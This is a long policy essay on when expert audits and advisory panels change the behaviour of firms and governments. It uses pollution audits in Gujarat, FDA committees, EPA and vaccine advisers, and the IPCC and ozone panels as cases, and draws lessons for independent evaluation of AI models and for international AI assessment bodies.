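About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' actual emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

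Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the Board gave plants just over the limit little reason to fear an accurate report. When its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when they found a plant above ten times the limit.

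The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in the auditors' behaviour. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also bad. This argument is reasonably persuasive, but the estimate depends so heavily on 1% of the readings that its size deserves little confidence.

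The reform also did not reach plants that skipped their audits. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, although the law allowed the Board to close them for this. The dirtiest plants seemed especially likely to skip audits when they could choose their auditors.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, whom the regulator usually punished, than the visits its staff chose. Because the extra visits mostly found moderate violations, they probably gave most plants little new reason to clean up.

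The staff concentrated inspections heavily on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations based on the experiment, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about individual plants.

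Whether randomness improves oversight depends on whose choice it replaces and how they were using that choice. One Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random, so factories could no longer pick lenient ones. The other selected inspection targets at random, which removed a choice the regulator had been making fairly well. A rule that fixed every test of an AI model in advance would have some of both effects, since it would keep the company from picking easy tests but also keep a good evaluator from following up on anything odd.

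### Mayors who learn about research

Accurate reports worked in Gujarat because the Board already punished the worst violators. Elsewhere, officials who receive evidence usually have to decide to do something new. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on whether officials do this, conducted with leaders from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In one experiment by Hjort and colleagues, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered to sell them the result of a real study of such a programme. The officials paid with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, giving up tickets worth about $36 on average. They offered more for large studies than for small ones. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards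 it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. The researchers found little sign that officials gave more weight to results they already agreed with, but cautioned that their data could not measure this precisely.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, a cheap method that had worked in several randomised trials. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the comparison group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points.

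That figure applies to mayors who attended, and only 37.9% of those invited did. If the invitation had no effect on the rest, it raised adoption by about 3.8 percentage points among all those invited, or one extra municipality for every 26 invitations. That is a decent result for a 45-minute session. The conditions were also fairly favourable, because the letters cost little, were easy to send and brought in money that the mayor could spend, and the session was organised by an association of municipalities that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues also concede that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, might have worked just as well.

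### Cities that ignored their own experiments

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to letters and other messages. The cities adopted a tested message in only 27% of cases, even though their own departments had helped to design the messages and had dealt with political and practical objections before each trial began.

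The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which messages cities adopted. According to *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins's blog post about the paper, cities adopted 25% of the messages that had appeared to backfire, 25% of those with a positive but statistically uncertain effect, and 30% of those with a clear positive effect. Larger effects may have helped somewhat, since adoption was 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38% in the third with the largest. But each third had only about 24 trials, so the difference is roughly four adoptions against nine, and DellaVigna and colleagues could not rule out chance. The evidence is too limited to show that results had no effect on adoption.

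Adoption depended much more on whether the city had been sending the message before the trial. Cities tended to keep new wording for a letter they already sent every year, but often dropped letters introduced for the trial. In an earlier draft of *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so postage costs alone do not explain it. They attributed most of it to organisational inertia. Researchers and practitioners who predicted the results had expected evidence to matter more than it did.

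If AI companies and ministries behave similarly, an evaluator's report is most likely to be acted on when it goes to a meeting that would take place anyway, with a decision already on the agenda. A report that requires a company to set up a new procedure may fail even if everyone who reads it is convinced. Outsiders would see this as resistance, even though nobody in the company had decided to reject the advice.

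### Decisions with an organised loser

The Brazilian and American results provide little evidence about whether officials would follow advice that threatens firms' profits, because the officials had hardly anything to lose. People who owe taxes may dislike receiving a reminder letter, but they do not lobby or hire lawyers to stop a mayor from sending it. AI developers have much more reason to fight advice to delay a profitable model by three months, or a law that exposes them to large fines.

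Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, randomly chose US congressional offices to be put in touch with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices then used more research in the bills they introduced. But a member of Congress can cite research in a bill that has no chance of passing, or to support a position the member already held, so the result does not show that evidence changed a vote.

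Politicians may also read evidence selectively when it bears on a political dispute. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave Danish politicians figures comparing service providers, and found that prior attitudes biased how they interpreted the figures, and that more evidence increased the bias. The Brazilian officials showed little bias of that kind, perhaps because few of them had a political stake in the exact effect of a childhood programme. Legislators could respond to evidence about AI in either way. Most might treat a finding about one model's safeguards as a technical matter this year and a partisan issue the next. If it became partisan, a longer report would not necessarily help.

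The audit reform in Gujarat did go against the interests of an organised group, the factory owners, who had already fought the audits in court. According to 3ie, a research funder that supported the experiment, the study's recommendations led the Board to approve changes to the audit scheme in 2012, and the revised scheme of January 2015 cited the findings. The new guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Both organisations have an interest in showing that research they backed had an effect, but a citation in the scheme itself is stronger evidence than most such claims have.

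In this case, experts helped change a rule that an industry disliked, but the regulator was not acting against its own wishes. The Board had helped design the experiment, it already regarded the old reports as useless, and the High Court had upheld the audit requirement. Giving a willing regulator a tested design and an argument against the factories is a smaller achievement than persuading a reluctant regulator.

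After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change their auditors regularly. This could have loosened the tie between auditors and clients. Congress left the requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, according to Duflo and colleagues' 2013 paper, although the Act did create a new body to oversee auditors. One episode cannot show why the former chairmen failed, but their expertise and standing were not enough to persuade Congress. In the Brazilian experiment, by contrast, less than an hour with a presenter was enough to change what some mayors did.

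### Carrying the results over to AI

In Gujarat, a second engineer could return to the same pipe ten days later and measure the same pollutant in the same units. But there is no agreed unit for how much an AI model could help someone make a pathogen. Two competent evaluators may reach different answers because one gave the model better tools or more attempts. If neither gets the model to do anything dangerous, it may be harmless, or both may have missed a method that works.

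This affects the accuracy bonus most. The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with a repeat measurement, which was a good stand-in for the truth as long as the two teams did not collude. If AI evaluators were paid for agreeing with one another, each could earn the most by running the standard tests and drawing the conventional conclusion, and one who correctly reported a danger that the others had missed would lose money.

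Some parts of an AI evaluation are easier to repeat. A second team could rerun recorded tests on the same version of the model to check the scores, and search the logs for tests the first team left out of its report. This would catch invented and omitted results, but not softened wording. The main problem in Gujarat was invented results, but softened wording may be more common in AI evaluations, so repeat checks would probably achieve less for AI than the 81% figure suggests.

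The Gujarat researchers could spread hundreds of plants among dozens of audit firms, and more firms volunteered than they could use. Only a few companies build frontier models, and few outsiders have the skills to examine them, so an evaluator assigned at random this year could expect to deal with the same company again soon, perhaps as an employer. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor must spend heavily to get to know a client, but that would also give the evaluator more time to become friendly with the people under review. They add that a market with few auditors can have an advantage because each has a valuable reputation to protect, though they think recent American history shows that reputation alone is not enough.

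Penalties differ too. In the year before the experiment, the Board had ordered power or water cut off at about 10% of the plants that later filed audits, so plants had a reason to clean up once auditors told the truth. An accurate report on an AI model may bring no penalty, in which case one could expect reporting to improve but not behaviour.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) ran a field experiment with US state legislators, described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. They worked with an AI policy organisation to email legislators about AI, and varied whether the message offered expert information or a story. Stories were as effective as expertise at getting legislators to engage with the material. That is slightly discouraging for expert bodies, since companies can tell stories too. But the experiment measured interest in a message, not willingness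 to vote against anyone's interests.

An experiment on AI auditors as convincing as Gujarat's would be hard to run. Suppose six developers took part and three were randomly placed under reformed rules. There are only 20 ways to choose those three, so even if they all did better than the other three, chance would produce that result one time in 20. Researchers could get more data by randomising individual evaluations within each company, but one set of rules might then affect how auditors work under the other. This seems to have happened in Gujarat, where audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old rules once they saw that the colleges might check those plants too.

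## The record of expert advice on drugs, pollution, vaccines and climate

Other fields have used expert panels for decades, often when an industry or a government stood to lose from the advice. Nobody assigned these panels at random, so their records are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat experiment. But they cover situations that the experiments did not, including a vote against a drug that its maker hoped would earn $18 billion a year, and ministers who removed advisers they disagreed with.

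### How often the FDA agrees with its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It can first ask a committee of outside experts to vote in public, but it does not have to follow the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared votes with decisions from 2010 to 2021 and found that they matched in 262 of 298 cases, or 88%. For new drugs, the position by November 2022 was:

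| Committee's vote | FDA approved | FDA had not approved |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 142 | 5 |
| Against approval | 20 | 40 |

These figures may overstate the committees' influence, because the committees and the FDA both favored most drugs and so would often have agreed by chance. If their decisions on new drugs had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 62% of the time.

Much of the remaining agreement could arise because the advisers and the FDA read the same clinical trials. Daval and colleagues add that advisers may predict what the FDA was already going to do, or that the FDA may organise a committee to favour the decision it wants. Counts of votes and decisions cannot rule out either possibility, because they do not show which way the FDA was leaning before the vote.

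Unfavourable committee votes are associated with slower approvals. Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because weak evidence leads to unfavourable votes and also slows applications. Companies may also have spent the time producing better evidence, although the FDA rarely asked a committee to review it. Advisers voted to delay approval of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until trial results arrived, but the FDA approved both before then.

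Whether the FDA looks stricter or more lenient than its advisers depends on how long after the vote one counts its actions. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 votes from 2008 to 2015 and counted only what the FDA did within a year of each vote. The FDA disagreed with its advisers in 22% of cases and was the stricter of the two in three-quarters of those. In the table above, it was the stricter in only 5 of 25 disagreements. On a one-year count, the new-drug data of Daval and colleagues also show the FDA as the stricter side, in 22 of 30 disagreements, but it approved most of those 22 drugs after the year had ended.

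The FDA was much less strict about products already on the market. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, Zhang and colleagues found 27 advisory votes on safety measures such as new warnings or withdrawal. A year after the vote, the FDA had taken a less restrictive course than its advisers recommended in 12 cases. Daval and colleagues, who followed drugs for longer, found only three such cases in 26 votes. Some of the FDA's inaction may therefore have been delay rather than refusal, though even a year's delay can leave patients exposed to a dangerous product.

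The FDA also chooses when to consult its advisory committees. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs going to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. An agency that stopped consulting its advisers whenever it expected unwelcome advice could keep a match rate of 88% indefinitely. In 2021 the FDA authorised a third dose of Pfizer's Covid vaccine for the general population without again consulting the committee that had declined to endorse it a few months earlier. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets the pattern as an attempt to avoid scrutiny before controversial reversals. That may be right, but meetings are expensive to prepare and the pandemic disrupted the agency's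 work, so the decline in meetings does not prove that the FDA was avoiding scrutiny.

### Aducanumab

The case of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, is more informative because investigators later obtained the internal documents. Biogen, the drug's maker, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent committee judged that they were unlikely to succeed. Biogen then reanalysed the data, and only one of the two trials seemed to show that the drug slowed patients' decline.

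*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between FDA officials and Biogen in the following year. The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, a format the agency had previously used only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. During drafting, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and put it in the company's section. The FDA's statisticians doubted the evidence, and an internal review later concluded that a joint document had been inappropriate when the agency's offices disagreed so much.

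Even so, ten of the committee's eleven voting members opposed approval in November 2020 and the other was uncertain, according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval*. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, a committee member and a co-author of the study by Daval and colleagues, thought the FDA had slanted some of its questions towards approval. So a one-sided briefing does not always produce the vote it favours, at least when members know the field well enough to see what is missing.

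In April 2021 an internal FDA council also reacted unfavourably to ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it would consider "accelerated approval" instead. This route is open to drugs that change something measurable that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, in this case the amount of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. The FDA approved the drug on this basis in June. The advisory committee had voted on the standard for ordinary approval, and the FDA never asked it whether removing plaque was a good enough reason to approve the drug.

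Kesselheim and two neurologists, David Knopman and Joel Perlmutter, resigned within days, so the committee lost a third of its members from outside government. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that some of the three thought the process had "made a mockery" of the committee's role. Their resignations drew attention to the decision but left the FDA with fewer critics on the panel for the next Alzheimer's drug.

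Aducanumab still failed commercially. Several large hospitals and insurers refused to use it or pay for it, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year but earned only $3 million from it in 2021. In January 2024 the company announced that it would discontinue the drug, saying it was reallocating resources and denying any concern about safety or effectiveness, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

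The committee's public vote probably made it easier for insurers to refuse to cover the drug, but they also had good reasons of their own. The trial results were available to them, and Biogen itself had calculated that the drug could cost Medicare $12 billion in one year. The advice may have mattered most to institutions that would save money by following it. An evaluator of AI models might likewise influence insurers and large customers more than the developer or the regulator, but only if those insurers and customers can read its report.

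### Advisers with ties to a company

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, compared the votes and financial interests of 1,379 FDA committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had odds of voting for it 1.49 times as high as members with no ties. For those who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting in favour, these ratios would correspond to chances of about 69% and 88% respectively. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no detectable bias.

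Someone paid by five rival companies may have no reason to favour any of them, which would explain the last result. Companies also invite people who already admire their products onto their advisory boards, so some of these committee members might have voted the same way without the money. Earlier, smaller studies had found no significant link between financial ties and votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

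*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, a later study by Cooper and Riskind (2019), casts more doubt on the link between financial ties and votes for approval. It found only a weak positive relation under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative one under a broader definition. Expertise predicted votes better than financial ties did. When Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise on the committees dropped sharply and votes for approval went up.

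One explanation is that people who know a class of drugs well are both harder to impress and more likely to have worked for its makers. The same is probably true of AI, where many of the people who best understand a frontier model have worked at a company that builds one. Banning everyone with past ties could leave a panel unable to tell when a company has left something out. Excluding people whose only tie is to the company under review would sacrifice less expertise and remove the group with the clearest bias in Pham-Kanter's data.

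Like the scientists on FDA committees, the patient and consumer representatives may have ties to industry. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that the agency has paid less attention to whether drug companies fund the organisations these representatives belong to.

### Studies that a company paid for

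A panel with no ties to industry still has to rely on research that industry may have funded. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the evidence on how much this matters in medicine. It combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

Medical Xpress (2017) reported that company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to have results that favoured the company's product, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64% of company-funded ones would. The conclusions of company-funded studies also matched their results less often than those of other studies, so some of the slant appeared only in the write-up.

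Lundh and colleagues concluded that the problems standard bias checks look for, such as doctors and patients knowing who was getting the real drug, could not explain the difference. A trial can pass these checks and still compare a new drug with too small a dose of its rival, or measure only the outcome most likely to improve. A company can also leave its disappointing trials unpublished. Part of the difference may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

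More recent data show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and about 80% of those with mixed funding. Both rates are high partly because successful trials attract more citations.

The effect was far larger for tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Thirty-nine concluded that it was not harmful, and authors with tobacco-industry ties had written 29 of those. After the researchers controlled for article quality, peer review, topic and year, authors with such ties still had 88 times the odds of finding no harm. That would raise a 10% chance of finding no harm to about 91%. The estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence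 interval 16 to 477), but even the low end would raise 10% to about 65%.

This result is especially relevant to assessment panels, because panels write review articles. The authors all had access to much the same studies, and the quality of their articles did not explain why they disagreed. The tobacco companies may have changed some authors' minds or just found people who already doubted the danger. The reviews are equally misleading to a government in either case.

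Besides paying for favourable research, tobacco companies attacked unfavourable research and tried to change the standards by which scientists judge evidence, according to a chapter published by the European Environment Agency. An AI panel could partly protect itself by recording who funded each study it uses and who chose the tests.

### Governments that replace their advisers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on air pollution with the help of a seven-member scientific committee. If the agency proposes a limit that differs in an important way from the committee's advice, the Clean Air Act requires it to explain why. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although the committee had recommended 13 or 14. A federal court ruled in 2009 that the agency had not adequately justified its choice, and in 2012 the agency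 lowered the limit to 12. A new president had taken office by then, so the advice and the ruling were not the only causes of the change.

A government can avoid having to explain why it rejected advice by changing who gives it. In October 2017 the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees, saying this would make the committees more independent. He did not bar scientists with industry funding. Federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020 because the agency had not properly explained it, but by then it had affected appointments for more than two years.

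In October 2018 Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded a panel of specialists on particle pollution that had been helping the seven-member committee. The committee told the agency that it needed their expertise and asked it to reinstate the panel or appoint a similar one, but the agency did neither. In October 2019 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted a meeting of twenty of the dismissed specialists near Washington. They held public sessions, as they would have for the agency, and recommended an annual limit between 8 and 10. Most of the official committee supported keeping the limit at 12, and the EPA kept it there in 2020.

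The EPA cut the limit from 12 to 9 in 2024, under a different president and after a new official committee had reviewed the evidence. The new limit was within the range the dismissed specialists had recommended, but a government that wanted cleaner air might well have chosen it without them. The specialists did make it harder to claim that the science supported 12. In November 2025 the EPA, under President Trump again, asked a court to strike down the new limit.

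Successive administrations can dismiss each other's advisers. The Biden administration removed every member of the air committee in 2021, on the grounds that the previous appointments had been improper, and the Trump administration removed their replacements in 2025. Each could say it was restoring independence. An adviser who expects to be removed after the next election has less reason to take on a five-year review.

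The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides whether to adopt its recommendations, and many insurers follow them. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., fired all 17 members and called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Tirrell and Christensen, 2026, *CDC vaccine advisory committee meeting canceled for next week*). The committee's rules already required members to disclose industry ties. Many of the replacements Kennedy appointed had expressed anti-vaccine views similar to his own.

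Changes to policy followed within months:

- In September 2025 the new committee recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, as Lee (2025), in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*, reported.
- In December it voted to delay the first hepatitis B dose to two months of age for babies whose mothers had tested negative. The CDC soon agreed, which ended a practice of nearly three decades, according to BioSpace's *Postponed ACIP Meeting Rescheduled for Mid-March*.
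- In January 2026 the government reduced the number of vaccines it recommends for children.

The hepatitis B change is better described as Kennedy's appointees recommending something close to what he already believed than as a case of advice followed. A researcher who only counted matches between votes and decisions would miss this difference. The official who formally decides had also changed, because the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, lost her job in August 2025 after 28 days. She later told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she agree in advance to approve the committee's recommendations, which he denied.

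Medical organisations sued, and in March 2026 a federal court blocked the changes to the membership and the childhood schedule. PhillyVoice's *Who should get flu, COVID or RSV shots this fall?* (2026) reported that the judge had found Kennedy's replacement of the members unlawful. The old committee did not resume work after the ruling. The order kept the panel from meeting with its current members, and its planned June session did not take place (Serebrov, 2026, *Uncertainty reigns as ACIP remains on court hold*).

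That left important questions unanswered, including whether to give babies an early extra dose of measles vaccine during an outbreak. In November, the health department was still accepting nominations for new members, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). A charter issued in June had narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. Critics fear the charter could help Kennedy restrict access further, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*.

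In September 2026 four medical societies published their own recommendations on flu, Covid and RSV vaccines, so doctors did not have to wait for the government. The societies based them on a review by the Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota. But their recommendations lack the legal force of those from the official committee, which since 1993 has been able to decide which vaccines a federal programme for children covers. No private group can take over that power. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' efforts "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one".

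Both Pruitt and Kennedy justified their changes as protection against conflicts of interest. Concern about such conflicts is reasonable, given the evidence on funding. But an official can also use a conflict-of-interest rule to get the advice they want, especially if they also pick the replacements and can decide which kinds of money count as a conflict.

### Climate summaries and the governments that approve them

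The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988, gives governments a formal role in writing its reports. Volunteer scientists draft a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, usually over several days, and must agree on every sentence by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it line by line.

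At the meeting in Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures from the draft summary that sorted countries by income and showed how much of the recent growth in emissions had come from rapidly developing economies. Several governments had objected to the figures, partly because they expected rivals to use them against them in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. The figures stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, an American economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the text summarising that subject. He said the only way to get agreement was to remove whatever made any government uncomfortable.

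The cuts slanted the approved summary, but the remaining text was accurate. Anyone could find the cuts by comparing the summary with the earlier draft and the full report. Outsiders cannot check a redacted AI evaluation this way because they never see the unredacted version.

The advantage of line-by-line approval is that a government will find it awkward to call a sentence false after agreeing to it, and the approving governments include major oil producers. In 1995, after objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, delegates settled on a statement that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence on global climate". The wording was cautious, but almost every government backed it.

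Approving a report does not commit governments to act on it, however. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a proposal for a UN climate conference to "welcome" the same report. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2023 than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. They might have risen even more without the IPCC's advice, but governments as a whole have not done what it implied.

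Governments have also influenced who leads the IPCC. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether it could have the chairman, Robert Watson, replaced. The following year the United States supported another candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, who won the vote. Pachauri had plenty of support from developing countries, so the memo may not have decided the result. Still, the episode shows that an international election gives the chair only limited protection when the voters are the governments receiving the advice.

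### Why the ozone panels had more effect

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC use by half. They later strengthened the treaty several times, and by 1996 rich countries had stopped nearly all production.

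DuPont's 1988 decision to stop making CFCs is unusually good evidence of expert influence because outsiders can see what the company said it wanted just before the experts reported, a record they usually lack. On 4 March the chairman of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

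But DuPont had less to lose than the letter suggests. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it had been working on substitutes, which were more expensive and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. An international ban would create a market for the substitutes and stop foreign competitors from undercutting DuPont. The panel may have convinced DuPont's managers that a ban was coming, so that it made sense to act before it arrived. That would be real influence on a company's decision, but such influence is much easier to achieve when the company has something else to sell, and oil producers had no comparable product ready to replace oil.

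An AI developer could be in DuPont's position if it had an expensive safety technique that its rivals lacked. It would then have a commercial reason to support an expert body that recommended making the technique compulsory. Its support would not prove it was willing to sacrifice profit for safety, though the rule might still be a good one.

The treaty's design also helped. It requires expert panels to report at least every four years, in time for governments to reconsider the controls. If governments tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification, so the meeting that receives the panels' reports can act on them. Similarly, the American cities kept new wording for letters they already sent but dropped letters that needed a new procedure.

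Governments ask the panels specific questions, such as whether an industry could manage without a given chemical by a certain date, but do not approve their reports line by line. To answer these questions, the technical panel has relied on engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals. Electronics firms, for example, helped to show that manufacturers could clean circuit boards without CFCs. Competitors and customers could challenge one another's claims, whereas a panel drawn from a single producer would have been a poor judge of them.

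We cannot tell from the two records how much each difference mattered. Phasing out CFCs affected a limited group of products made by a few dozen companies, whereas fossil fuels are used throughout the economy, so the ozone panels' procedures would probably have achieved much less on climate change. A comparison of the UN's AI panel with the IPCC should cover what governments could decide after reading the AI panel's reports, as well as who sits on it.

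### Rules that make advice harder to dismiss

Publishing votes lets advice reach people beyond the body that asked for it. The FDA could overrule its committee on aducanumab, but insurers could still learn that no member had supported approval. A published vote is worth less if officials can later approve the product on grounds the committee never considered. Members should therefore be able to add their own questions, and an agency that changes its reasons after a vote should have to ask the committee to vote again.

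In 2009 the EPA had to defend its particle limit because it had a duty to respond to expert advice and a court could judge whether its reasons were good enough. Without a court or some other body that can reject a bad explanation, a minister may answer with boilerplate. The duty also gives a government more reason to control who writes the recommendations, because unwelcome ones can cause it more trouble.

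A duty to respond therefore works best alongside protected tenure, meaning fixed terms that a minister cannot end just because the advice is unwelcome. The vaccine advisers had no protection strong enough to prevent their dismissal. The court ruled nine months later, and its ruling left the country with a committee that could not meet. Staggered terms and several appointing bodies would make it harder to replace a whole panel at once. A government could still stop calling meetings, as the FDA increasingly did, so the law would also need to specify when the government must consult the panel.

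A government gains less from dismissing advisers who can still speak afterwards. The particle specialists could reconvene because they had university jobs and most of the research they needed was already public. An outside evaluator at an AI company is in a weaker position, because if the company ends the arrangement, the evaluator loses access to the models and may still be bound by a confidentiality agreement. The rights to publish after dismissal and to keep the evidence have to be in the contract before the work starts.

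## International scientific assessments of AI

The group that writes the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel both review AI research for governments. They work from published studies, so they have no access agreement that a company could end. But neither can make a company hand anything over, and their reports usually lack results that developers never publish. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the group and co-chairs the panel.

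### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The British government commissioned a review of the research at the summit and put Yoshua Bengio in charge. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, each shortly before another international AI summit.

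About a hundred researchers contributed to each full edition of the International AI Safety Report, and staff at the UK AI Security Institute run the secretariat. The governments that back the project nominate advisers, who comment on drafts. Companies and civil society groups have also commented, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers decide the final text. A government that backs the report therefore commits itself to less than one that approves an IPCC summary.

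*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) lists 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD as backers of the International AI Safety Report. Britain, China, India and the United States all backed the first full edition. The United States did not back the second, although American officials reportedly commented on drafts, and it seems to have given no public reason. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies more generally, since it had announced in January 2026 that it was leaving 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

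The second edition still came out on schedule. However, the US government, which has the most power over frontier developers because most of them are American, is now the least committed to the report's findings.

### How the UN panel was set up

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a list of 40, with no more than two from any country.

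In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint all 40 panel members for three years. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans still joined, since members don't represent their governments.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) explains that it leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse because governments limited the panel's mandate to non-military uses of AI. Neither governments nor UN officials approve what the panel writes, but this limit meant that a government could avoid scrutiny of its military AI without editing the report.

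The members wrote the report in about three months. The fullest account of how they worked is the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of a General Assembly briefing on 19 June. Members chose which of seven working groups to join, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. At the end, any member could refuse to sign off and have the disagreement printed in the report, but nobody did. Bengio said this rule meant that no single member could veto the majority's view.

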